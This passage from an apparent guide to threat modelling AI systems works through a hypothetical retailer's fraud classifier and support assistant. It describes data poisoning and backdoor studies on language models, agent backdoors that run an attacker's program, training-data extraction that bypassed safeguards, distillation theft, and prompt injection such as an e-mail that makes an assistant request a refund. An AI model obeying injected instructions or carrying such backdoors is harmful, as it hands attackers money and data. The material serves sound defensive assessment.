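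- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one case or a few. An indiscriminate attack will settle for any error of the right type.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of every sort that the system becomes useless.

The scheme applies easily to the retailer. A fraudster who bribes an employee to mislabel cases is carrying out a causative attack, and one who rewords claims until the classifier accepts them is carrying out an exploratory attack. Both attacks violate integrity. Causing the classifier to flag so many honest customers that the retailer switched it off would be an attack on availability. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues returned to the scheme in 2010 and used it to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

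In their 2006 scheme, Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard in security, that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the system uses, and they did not grade attackers by how much they know. Later work distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a grey-box attacker has some, and a black-box attacker has little or none. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have. White-box analysis is still useful for assessing how a system would withstand the worst case.

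Xiong and colleagues point out that even a black-box attacker can guess roughly what sort of data a model uses. Someone attacking the retailer's classifier can safely assume that it uses the amount, the wording and the customer's history. With partial knowledge, an attacker could also collect similar data, label it with the system's own answers, and practise on it. The retailer would therefore be unwise to rely on keeping the classifier's design secret.

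The NIST taxonomy uses all three descriptions and treats predictive and generative AI separately. The retailer has one system of each type.

| | Predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier | Generative AI, such as the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goals | Disrupt the service, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information | The same, plus getting around the owner's limits on use |
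| Attacker's capabilities | Control over training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it judges; sending queries | Control over training data, the model or material it reads while in use; sending queries |
| Attacker's knowledge | From none to full | From none to full |

The taxonomy also separates attackers who can set the labels on training data from those who cannot. A dishonest employee of the retailer can mark a fraudulent claim as genuine. An outsider has to submit claims that honest staff will approve and hope that enough of them change the classifier's output. This attack is slower and less certain.

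Capability is probably the most useful of the three descriptions for a defender. The retailer can decide who labels cases, who edits help articles and how many claims one customer may submit in a week, but it can't change what fraudsters want and has limited control over what they know.

As of December 2026, NIST still lists the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues as final. It has noted an error on page x, in the index of attack types, so anyone copying identifiers from the index should check them against the main text. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional cyberattacks and failures that involve no attacker, so it is not a complete list of threats.

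### Methods and catalogues made for AI

#### STRIDE-AI and attack trees

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts STRIDE to machine learning and starts from assets rather than a diagram. The team lists the assets at each stage of the life cycle, including data sets, models and the software that trains them. It then uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique, to identify what each asset is supposed to do and how it could fail. Finally, the team works out which security property each failure would damage and matches that property to a STRIDE category. Labelled data, for example, needs integrity and authenticity, so the team looks for tampering and spoofing.

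Because the method begins with failures, it can identify accidents that ordinary STRIDE would miss. But it takes more work and requires people who understand how models fail. It was also developed before companies began connecting language models to tools, so it gives little help with instructions hidden in text.

Analysts use attack trees to examine one threat in depth. They write the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then break each of those down in turn. Some branches are alternatives, and others list conditions that must all hold. Mauri and Damiani drew such trees for a renewable energy company that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings. An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the power stations sign the readings cryptographically, which prevents an attacker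 from adding false readings but not from changing the labels, because the company adds those later.

The retailer could make the same mistake by protecting its claims database carefully but leaving the labels open to anyone in the fraud team. A tree exposes this sort of gap well, but it is a poor way to discover threats because somebody must first think of the goal at the top.

#### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, and includes mitigations and case studies. An analyst can use it to check a list of threats or to describe an attack as a sequence of steps.

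In February MITRE (2026) used ATLAS in the second way. Its researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant human supervision, and looked for techniques that attackers used repeatedly. A control against one of these techniques could interrupt several attacks, so the mapping helps a firm decide where to spend money.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grows quickly. Version 5.0.0 contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By November 2025, version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, and in May MITRE (2026) described further techniques, mitigations and case studies. A firm should record which version it used so that an analyst who repeats the exercise later can tell whether a new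 threat comes from a change in the system or in the catalogue.

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, while the higher grades cover demonstrations on realistic systems and use in real attacks. The grades help a team with a long list of techniques decide which to discuss first, though a low grade may only mean that no victim has reported the attack.

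MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, adds techniques that target or use AI. A firm that already works from ATT&CK should use ATLAS as well, and keep using ATT&CK, because a thief who wants the retailer's classifier may find it easier to steal an employee's password than to attack the model.

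#### The OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange, which contains the *General controls* and *Development-time threats* pages, groups threats into those that arise during development, those that arise through normal use of the model, and attacks on the system while it runs. It also lists six types of impact, such as leaked training data or manipulated behaviour. In the risk analysis section, readers answer questions about their system to identify the threats that apply. The guide has separate overviews for firms that train or fine-tune a generative model and firms that use one unmodified, so the retailer could skip much of the material on training when it assesses the assistant.

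OWASP updates the guide continuously without numbered editions, so a firm should record the date it consulted the guide. OWASP also states that it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090. Checking threats against both documents therefore gives a firm less independent confirmation than it might expect. ATLAS would be a better cross-check because it draws on case studies.

#### MAESTRO

MAESTRO is a threat modelling method for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to choose and carry out actions. Ken Huang published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem in which agents interact with people and each other. A team using it looks for threats within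 each layer, then for threats that pass between layers.

The search for threats across layers is the most valuable part, because two teams that each examined one layer could both miss an attack that spans them. For example, someone who alters a help article attacks the data layer, but the damage appears when the assistant pays a refund. For a single assistant with one tool, however, seven layers are probably more than the retailer needs.

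#### Choosing between them

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Main gap | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A data-flow diagram | Threats for each element | Depends on analysts knowing attacks on AI; ignores accidents | The convention for overlapping categories |
| STRIDE-AI | A list of assets across the life cycle | Failures, the properties they damage and the matching threats | Little on language models that use tools | The asset list |
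| Attack tree | One attacker's goal | The routes to that goal and the conditions for each | Finds nothing outside the chosen goal | Assumptions behind any branch removed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Reported attacks and research | Techniques, mitigations and sequences of steps | Does not cover how a particular firm connects its systems | Version number |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Questions about the system | Applicable threats with controls | Short on agents | Date consulted |
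| MAESTRO | A seven-layer view of an agent system | Threats within and between layers | Heavy for small systems | Which layers the team examined |

These methods serve different purposes, and a firm can combine them. A sensible minimum is to use a data-flow diagram with STRIDE to find threats, then check the result against one catalogue. The firm can add an attack tree for the two or three threats that worry it most.

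Ditz and colleagues apply the procedure to human oversight of AI systems, treating the overseers' login details, understanding of the system and freedom from outside pressure as assets that an attacker might target.

### The retailer's threat model

The retailer's main assets are the money it can pay out, its customers' personal data, the labelled fraud cases, the classifier, the help articles and the instructions it gives the assistant. It also wants to protect honest customers from false accusations of fraud.

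In the first half of the diagram, a customer e-mails the assistant application. The application looks up the customer's order record and relevant help articles, which the retailer's writers maintain. It combines all of this with the retailer's instructions into a prompt, sends the prompt to the supplier's hosted model and receives an answer. It then replies to the customer or sends a refund request to the refund service.

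In the second half, the refund service passes the claim to the fraud classifier, which returns a score. If the score is low, the service pays up to £200. If it is high, the claim goes to a member of the fraud team, who decides whether it is genuine and stores the case with a label. Once a month, a training job reads the labelled cases and writes a new classifier to the model store, and the live system loads it from there. The assistant application and the refund service both write to a log.

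This small system has four outside parties (customers, the supplier, writers and fraud staff), four processes, five stores and 18 flows. The STRIDE convention gives 8 questions for the outside parties, 24 for the processes, 16 for the stores and 54 for the flows, or 102 in all. Two people could get through them in a day or so if they dismissed the obvious ones quickly.

The retailer marks four trust boundaries:

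- The **customer boundary** separates customers from the retailer's systems. Anyone can send text across it.
- The **supplier boundary** separates the retailer from the hosted model. Customer data goes out and answers come back.
- The **refund boundary** separates the assistant application from the refund service, where text turns into money.
- The **training boundary** separates the fraud team's labels from the training job. Whatever crosses it shapes the next classifier.

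| Threat | STRIDE category | Where it enters | What the attacker needs | First response to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an e-mail makes the assistant request a refund | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Customer boundary | An e-mail account | Refund service checks the order for itself |
| Someone plants an instruction in a help article | Tampering | Help article store | A writer's account | A second person approves edits |
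| A fraudster poses as a customer to learn about an order | Spoofing | Customer boundary | The customer's name and e-mail address | Require a login before using order data |
| Someone at the supplier reads customer data in prompts | Information disclosure | Supplier boundary | Access to the supplier's systems | Send only the data the answer needs |
| A customer denies asking for a refund, and nobody can show what triggered it | Repudiation | Refund boundary | Gaps in the log | Log each prompt, answer and request together |
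| A flood of long e-mails delays replies and runs up the supplier's bill | Denial of service | Customer boundary | A simple script | Limit messages per sender |
| Mislabelled cases teach the classifier to accept fraud | Tampering | Training boundary | A fraud team account, or influence over someone who has one | Relabel a sample and test each new version |
| A fraudster rewords claims until the classifier accepts one | No close match | Customer boundary | Several attempts and sight of the results | Limit attempts and review a sample of accepted claims |

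The help article threat crosses none of the four boundaries because the writers work for the retailer, so an analyst who checked only the boundaries would have missed it. It appears in the table because STRIDE requires analysts to consider tampering with every data store.

#### The e-mail that triggers a refund

In the first threat, every component does what its designers intended. The application puts the e-mail into the prompt, the model follows an instruction in it, and the refund service receives a properly formed request from an application that has permission to make one. The classifier may not help, because it was trained on claims written by customers and this request comes from the assistant.

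The attack succeeds only if the instruction reaches the model, the model follows it, and the refund service accepts the result. The retailer can't keep strangers' text away from an assistant whose job is to read e-mails, and it can't guarantee how the model will respond. It can control what the refund service accepts. Whatever the model has read, the service can check in its own records that the order exists, belongs to the sender and hasn't already been refunded.

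The £200 limit caps the loss from each refund but not the number of refunds. If 50 such e-mails succeeded, the retailer would lose up to £10,000. A daily limit on the total the assistant can refund would cap the combined loss each day, and the team might never have thought of it without tracing the money across the refund boundary.

#### The labels that weaken the classifier

The mislabelling threat develops much more slowly. Suppose in March a member of the fraud team marks 40 fraudulent claims from friends as genuine. The classifier does not change until the next monthly retraining. It is then somewhat more likely to accept similar claims, and the losses begin in April. If the retailer keeps old cases in its training data, the 40 labels will keep influencing every later version, even after the employee has left. Someone investigating the April losses would find no break-in and a classifier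 that appeared to work normally.

Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect in a system that keeps learning. They suggested testing the newly trained model on a set of known attacks and variations on them. The retailer could keep a fixed set of proven frauds, which the fraud team should not be able to edit, and refuse to release any classifier that misses more of them than the last one did.

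The same test might also catch accidental labelling mistakes, so the retailer can choose this control without knowing whether it faces an attacker.

#### Checking the result

The retailer could first check its table against the three examples in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. The mislabelling threat is a form of data poisoning, but the table omits the other two. The retailer may decide that few people would bother to copy a classifier trained on one shop's refunds. Model inversion deserves more thought, because the training cases contain personal data. The table also omits events without an attacker, such as the supplier replacing the hosted model with one that handles refunds differently. The team should add these threats or record why it left them out.

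## Which weaknesses of the data and the model should an assessment cover?

An assessment that goes beyond the three examples in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 should cover evasion, data poisoning, compromised pre-trained models and four kinds of attack on confidentiality. Nearly all of these weaknesses come from how a model learns from data, so a scanner for faults in program code will miss them.

### Evasion

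Evasion leaves the model alone and changes only the input. OWASP's *Threats through use* lists the integrity of the model's behaviour as what suffers.

Researchers usually write the attacker's task as a formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the model and *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change, *δ*, whose size must not exceed a limit, *ε*, and chooses it to make the loss as large as possible. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small.

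Small changes can have a large effect because a model combines many values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 1,000 values by either 1 or −1 and adds the results. Moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the total by 10. Larger models are more complicated, but they may behave roughly like this when the changes are small. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists this among several proposed explanations. Another is that models rely on patterns that predict the answer well but that people would not notice or use.

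A white-box attacker can use the model's weights to calculate which change to the input raises the loss fastest, while a black-box attacker has to submit variations and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model. OWASP calls these open-box and closed-box evasion, and also lists evasion that follows data poisoning.

The limit *ε* makes sense for photographs, where people cannot see a small enough change. It suits fraud less well, because a reworded claim only has to produce a refund and need not resemble the original. A classifier that resists tiny changes may still accept a complete rewrite. The retailer's tester should therefore replace the size limit with a realistic one, by listing what a customer can change (the wording, the item, the amount, the timing) and what is harder to change, such as the age of the account.

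In practice, evasion matters most where someone profits from a wrong decision and can try repeatedly to cause one, as with spam filters, malware scanners and fraud checks. It matters much less for a model that forecasts umbrella sales, because hardly anyone gains from fooling it.

An assessor should ask for the error rate on inputs designed to fool the model, since accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to it. They should also check what outsiders can learn from the output each time they try to fool the model. A fraudster who sees an exact score can tell whether the last rewording helped, but learns much less from a yes or no.

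### Data poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning takes place before or during training. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* covers several techniques, including label flipping and clean-label poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker changes the answers attached to training examples, as the dishonest employee did in the retailer's threat model. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct and the harm comes from the choice or design of the examples, so checking only for wrong labels will not find it.

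Some poisoning makes the whole model worse, which is a loss of availability if the model becomes unusable. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same design. The damage grew roughly as a non-integer power of the poisoned share. They prove that under smooth, well-behaved conditions the damage should grow with the square of the share, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In one version of their simplified model, the power is always below 1. If it were one half, cutting the poison to a tenth would still leave about a third of the damage. A firm shouldn't assume that a small amount of bad data does almost no harm.

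A *backdoor* is harder to notice because the attacker makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. This is mainly an attack on integrity, although the attacker can choose behaviour that affects confidentiality or availability instead.

#### The 2025 study of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a larger training set dilutes the poison. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

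The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

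The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data had little effect.

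The team also found this pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack.

The result is limited to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which does little harm. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic also points out that getting any poisoned documents into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing the number needed.

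#### Getting the poison in, and keeping it there

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of a public image data set for about $60. Such attacks target data sets that consist of links, because anyone who buys an expired web address controls what later downloaders receive from it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a different route, public comment sections. The researchers scanned 181,857 web pages and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated adding poisoned comments. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker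 would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with a program. Advertisements, which the researchers also tested, did not work because their content never reached the extracted text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives later training. They built AI agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and poisoned only the first stage of training. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that a user might mention anyway. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker had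 to plant.

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look stronger than a single try would. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7%. But an agent in daily use might well encounter the trigger 32 times.

The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, compared with 20% in the matching run with the full amount. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to one easy behaviour, and a more complicated one may need far more poisoned documents.

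The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company to another, and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million. The two teams planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, and neither used a model close in size to the one the retailer rents.

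None of these experiments gives a usable number for the retailer's own classifier, because the classifier is much smaller and learns from labelled cases. But they show that a rule such as "no more than 1% of our data may come from unverified sources" is a poor risk criterion. It is better to ask who can add or label a case, and whether the firm can trace each case to that person. Good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

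### Compromised pre-trained models and adapters

A firm that downloads a model also inherits any weaknesses introduced during its training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from model poisoning, in which the model has learned to do something harmful when a trigger appears. This behaviour is spread across the model's weights, and Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors like this in earlier research by Anthropic.

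The attacker needs somebody to download a poisoned model but does not need access to the victim's systems. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an openly available model in an hour for under $100.

Adapters carry the same risk. An adapter is a file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves, and people share adapters freely because they are much smaller than whole models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor worked at least 90% of the time with 23 poisoned training examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and with only 15 on one with 7 billion. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning aimed at particular tasks, reports successful attacks with as few as 10 examples. Some of the models learned to insert any item from a category,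 such as a year or a place, so searching their output for one suspicious word would not have revealed the pattern.

The consequences are worst when the model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

#### Malicious code in a model file

A model file can also contain malware. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which can store instructions as well as numbers. A program that loads such a file may run those instructions before anyone uses the model, and they can do anything the program has permission to do. This puts confidentiality, integrity and availability at risk. Formats such as safetensors avoid this problem because they hold only the weights and a description of them, but the download may still include separate malicious scripts that someone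 could run.

Neither a safe file format nor a digital signature protects against a backdoor in the weights. A signature shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data. The firm needs to check the model's behaviour separately from the file.

#### How well a test can find a backdoor

Checking the behaviour is difficult if the tester does not know the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that looks for the task an attacker has probably poisoned, then tests the model on it. In three runs on 108 poisoned models, the full method named the right task for 53 to 56. Even when the researchers supplied the task, it detected only 61 to 64 of the models. It performed worst at the lightest of three levels of poisoning, where it was right for 11 or 12 of 36 models.

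The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, so an assessor should take its warnings seriously. But it misses about half of the poisoned models, which makes a clean result weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The assessor should record such a result as "no backdoor found by this method" rather than "no backdoor".

The retailer's choice of source therefore matters more than any scan. If the retailer ever builds its fraud classifier on a downloaded language model, it should take the model from a publisher it can identify, keep the exact version, and first load the file on a machine with no access to customer data.

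### Attacks on confidentiality

People often confuse four attacks that extract information from a model by querying it. Each exposes different information, and a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to the others.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | A named customer was once the subject of a fraud check |
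| Model inversion | What the training examples behind an answer look like | A typical claim that staff labelled as fraud |
| Extraction of training data | The actual content of training examples | A customer's e-mail, if a language model trained on it |
| Model theft | How to build a working copy of the model | An imitation fraud classifier to practise on |

#### Membership inference

The fact that a record is in the training data can itself be sensitive. The retailer's classifier was trained on claims that staff examined because they looked suspicious, so anyone who can show that a customer's claim is in that data learns that the retailer once suspected the customer.

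The attack works because a model usually fits its training examples slightly better than other examples. A good fit alone proves little, since some records are easy for any model. Stronger attacks therefore train many *reference models*, some with the record and some without it, and compare the target model with both groups. The attacker calculates a ratio:

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in training data})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in training data})}$$

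Here *s* is the target model's score on the record, such as its loss. If the ratio is 20, that score is 20 times more likely from a model trained on the record than from one that wasn't. The attacker classifies the record as a training member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Average accuracy is a misleading way to judge such a test. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first labels only ten people as members, all correctly. The second labels 510 members and 500 non-members as members. Both are right about 1,010 of the 2,000 people, an accuracy of 50.5%, which is barely better than chance. But the first exposes ten people, while an attacker learns almost nothing about anyone from the second.

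Testers therefore fix a low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly identifies as members, and report the *true-positive rate*, the share of members that it correctly identifies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one non-member in 1,000, random guessing would also identify 0.1% of members. An attack that identifies 1% of members at that rate is ten times better than guessing.

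Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test one of the strongest attacks. Their models had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters. Their main measure was the chance that the attack scores a random member of the training data higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data, this chance ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size.

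Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. Training a model of 44 million parameters twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the measure from 0.620 to 0.744. Small firms are exposed to this problem because they often train for many passes on a few thousand records. The retailer's classifier may well leak more about membership than a huge language model does. The measure is also an average, so a modest figure doesn't mean that the most unusual records are safe.

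Hayes and colleagues warn about earlier studies that reported values around 0.8. Those studies took their members from before a model's training cut-off date and their non-members from after it, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer text. The retailer should take both groups of claims in its own test from the same months.

#### Model inversion

An attacker who tries model inversion submits a guess and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's score for a chosen answer. The result tends to resemble the training examples with that answer. If each answer stands for one person, as in face recognition, the result may resemble that person. The retailer's classifier only separates fraudulent claims from genuine ones, so the attacker would probably get a blurred picture of a typical fraudulent claim.

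A more realistic danger is that someone who knows most of a customer's record could use the scores to work out the rest. This normally takes many queries and exact scores. The retailer's customers learn only whether a refund arrived, so the retailer can give inversion a low priority as long as that stays true. The assessor should check who else can read the scores, including staff and any outside supplier.

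#### Extraction of training data

Language models can memorise some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused or finished, or until their budget ran out. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly.

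Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract the text from Claude and GPT, but not from Gemini or Grok.

These are the best results from single runs with different settings, so they do not rank the models fairly. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was already known to have memorised, and famous books probably appear many times in training data. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would repeat a private e-mail that appears once. But they show that a supplier's safeguards are not proof that a model cannot repeat its training data.

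The retailer's assistant uses a rented model that it has not trained on customer e-mails, so this risk is mostly the supplier's. That would change if the retailer fine-tuned a model on old correspondence. It should then remove personal details before training and test afterwards whether the model can complete e-mails from their opening words. Passing a membership inference test would not be enough, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction.

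#### Model theft through queries

Copying a model through queries is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. An attacker who copies a model this way does not obtain the original weights but may get much of the same ability. OWASP's *Input threats* lists this threat as model exfiltration, but names differ between catalogues.

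The largest known cases concern language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer might reach, so a per-account limit would probably not have stopped them.

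In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including these three. Their joint advisory describes how the companies spread their requests across several providers and routes so that no single provider would notice. Defenders therefore need to look for patterns across accounts.

Such defences may work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company can't easily count copying through routes it has not discovered.

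A fraudster could want a rough copy of one shop's fraud classifier to practise on, although nobody is likely to run 24,000 accounts to make one. The retailer's limit on attempts would then protect less than it seems to, because the fraudster would make most of the attempts on the copy. So the retailer should add model theft to its threat model as a step towards evasion, and look for groups of accounts that submit similar claims.

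### What to ask for

The table lists what an assessor can reasonably request for each weakness. The supplier of a rented model may refuse some of these requests, and the assessor should record any refusal as a gap in the evidence.

| Weakness | Life-cycle stage | Access the attacker needs | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Operation | Ability to submit inputs; weights make it easier | Error rate on inputs designed to fool the model, with the changes and number of attempts allowed |
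| Data poisoning | Data collection, labelling and retraining | Ability to add or label data, directly or through public sources | Origin of each batch, list of people who can label, results of relabelling a sample |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model or adapter | Choice of model | Ability to publish a model that the firm downloads | Publisher, exact version, known training data, method and miss rate of any backdoor test |
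| Malicious code in a model file | Choice of model and deployment | The same | File format, scan results, proof that the first load took place in isolation |
| Membership inference | Operation | Queries, usually with scores; similar data for reference models | True-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, with members and non-members from the same period |
| Model inversion | Operation | Many queries with detailed scores | List of who can read exact scores, results of attempts to recover a missing detail |
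| Extraction of training data | Operation | Ability to prompt a generative model | Share of sampled training texts that the model completes, and how the firm removed personal data |
| Model theft | Operation | Many queries, often through many accounts | Query limits, monitoring across accounts, agreement between a test copy and the original |

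## Which weaknesses arise when a model reads untrusted text and uses tools?

The retailer's support assistant reads text from strangers and can pay out money, whereas its fraud classifier only returns a score. The assistant therefore has weaknesses that depend little on the model's training. Even if the supplier's model had no backdoors, an e-mail could make the assistant request a refund.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

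Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the system, while indirect prompt injection comes from content the model reads while working for that person, such as a web page, a shared document or an e-mail. In the indirect case, the user does nothing wrong and may not notice anything unusual.

Direct and indirect prompt injection differ mainly in whose permissions the attacker gets. An attacker who injects instructions directly works through their own account, so a well-built system lets them reach only their own data, and the firm can block the account afterwards. An attacker who injects them indirectly gets the victim's permissions. If a finance director's AI assistant follows an instruction in an e-mail, it does so with the director's access to the firm's financial accounts. The sender needs no account on the system and can send the same text to thousands of people.

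Indirect injection is also harder to filter. A firm can reasonably treat a user's attempt to rewrite the assistant's rules as suspicious, but documents are full of legitimate instructions. An e-mail may ask the reader to reply by Friday or forward an invoice, and the retailer's help articles are mostly steps to follow. Wording alone doesn't show whether the assistant should act on an instruction, because that depends on who wrote it and whom the assistant is working for.

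The retailer's customer e-mails fall between the two types. The customer writes to the assistant directly, but the assistant requests refunds with the retailer's permissions. The e-mail may also contain somebody else's words, such as a message the customer forwarded without reading to the end. The threat model should therefore record who could have written each piece of text and whose permissions the assistant has when reading it, since this is more useful than labelling the e-mail as one type or the other.

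### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The software developer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one system, of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He had already seen attackers use instructions to steal data through this combination in about a dozen products (Willison, 2025).

Data theft becomes much harder if an assistant has no private data, cannot send data out, or does not read text from outsiders. If it has no private data, it may still send out nonsense, but it has no secrets to reveal. If it cannot send data out, an injected instruction can still mislead the user, but the attacker receives nothing. If it reads only the firm's own text, outsiders have nowhere to put an instruction, although a dishonest employee could still plant one.

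A model with tools can leak data by e-mail or through channels that are easier to overlook. A web address can carry data, because whoever runs the server can record the full address that a program requests. Search queries and calendar invitations can also carry data out.

The trifecta concerns stolen data. A firm needs a stricter test for actions, because untrusted text and a tool that does something valuable are enough for an attack. An assistant that could pay refunds but had no access to customer records would pass Willison's test, yet a hostile e-mail could still cost the retailer £200.

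The retailer's assistant has all three parts of the trifecta, since it sees order records, reads strangers' e-mails and sends replies. Its main protection is that the application, rather than the model, looks up the order and retrieves only the sender's. An injected instruction can therefore expose only that order. If a developer later let the model search all orders to help customers who had lost their order number, an attacker could request another customer's address by e-mail and receive it in the reply. ETSI requires firms to repeat threat modelling when a new setting creates security risks, a rule meant for changes like this.

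### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

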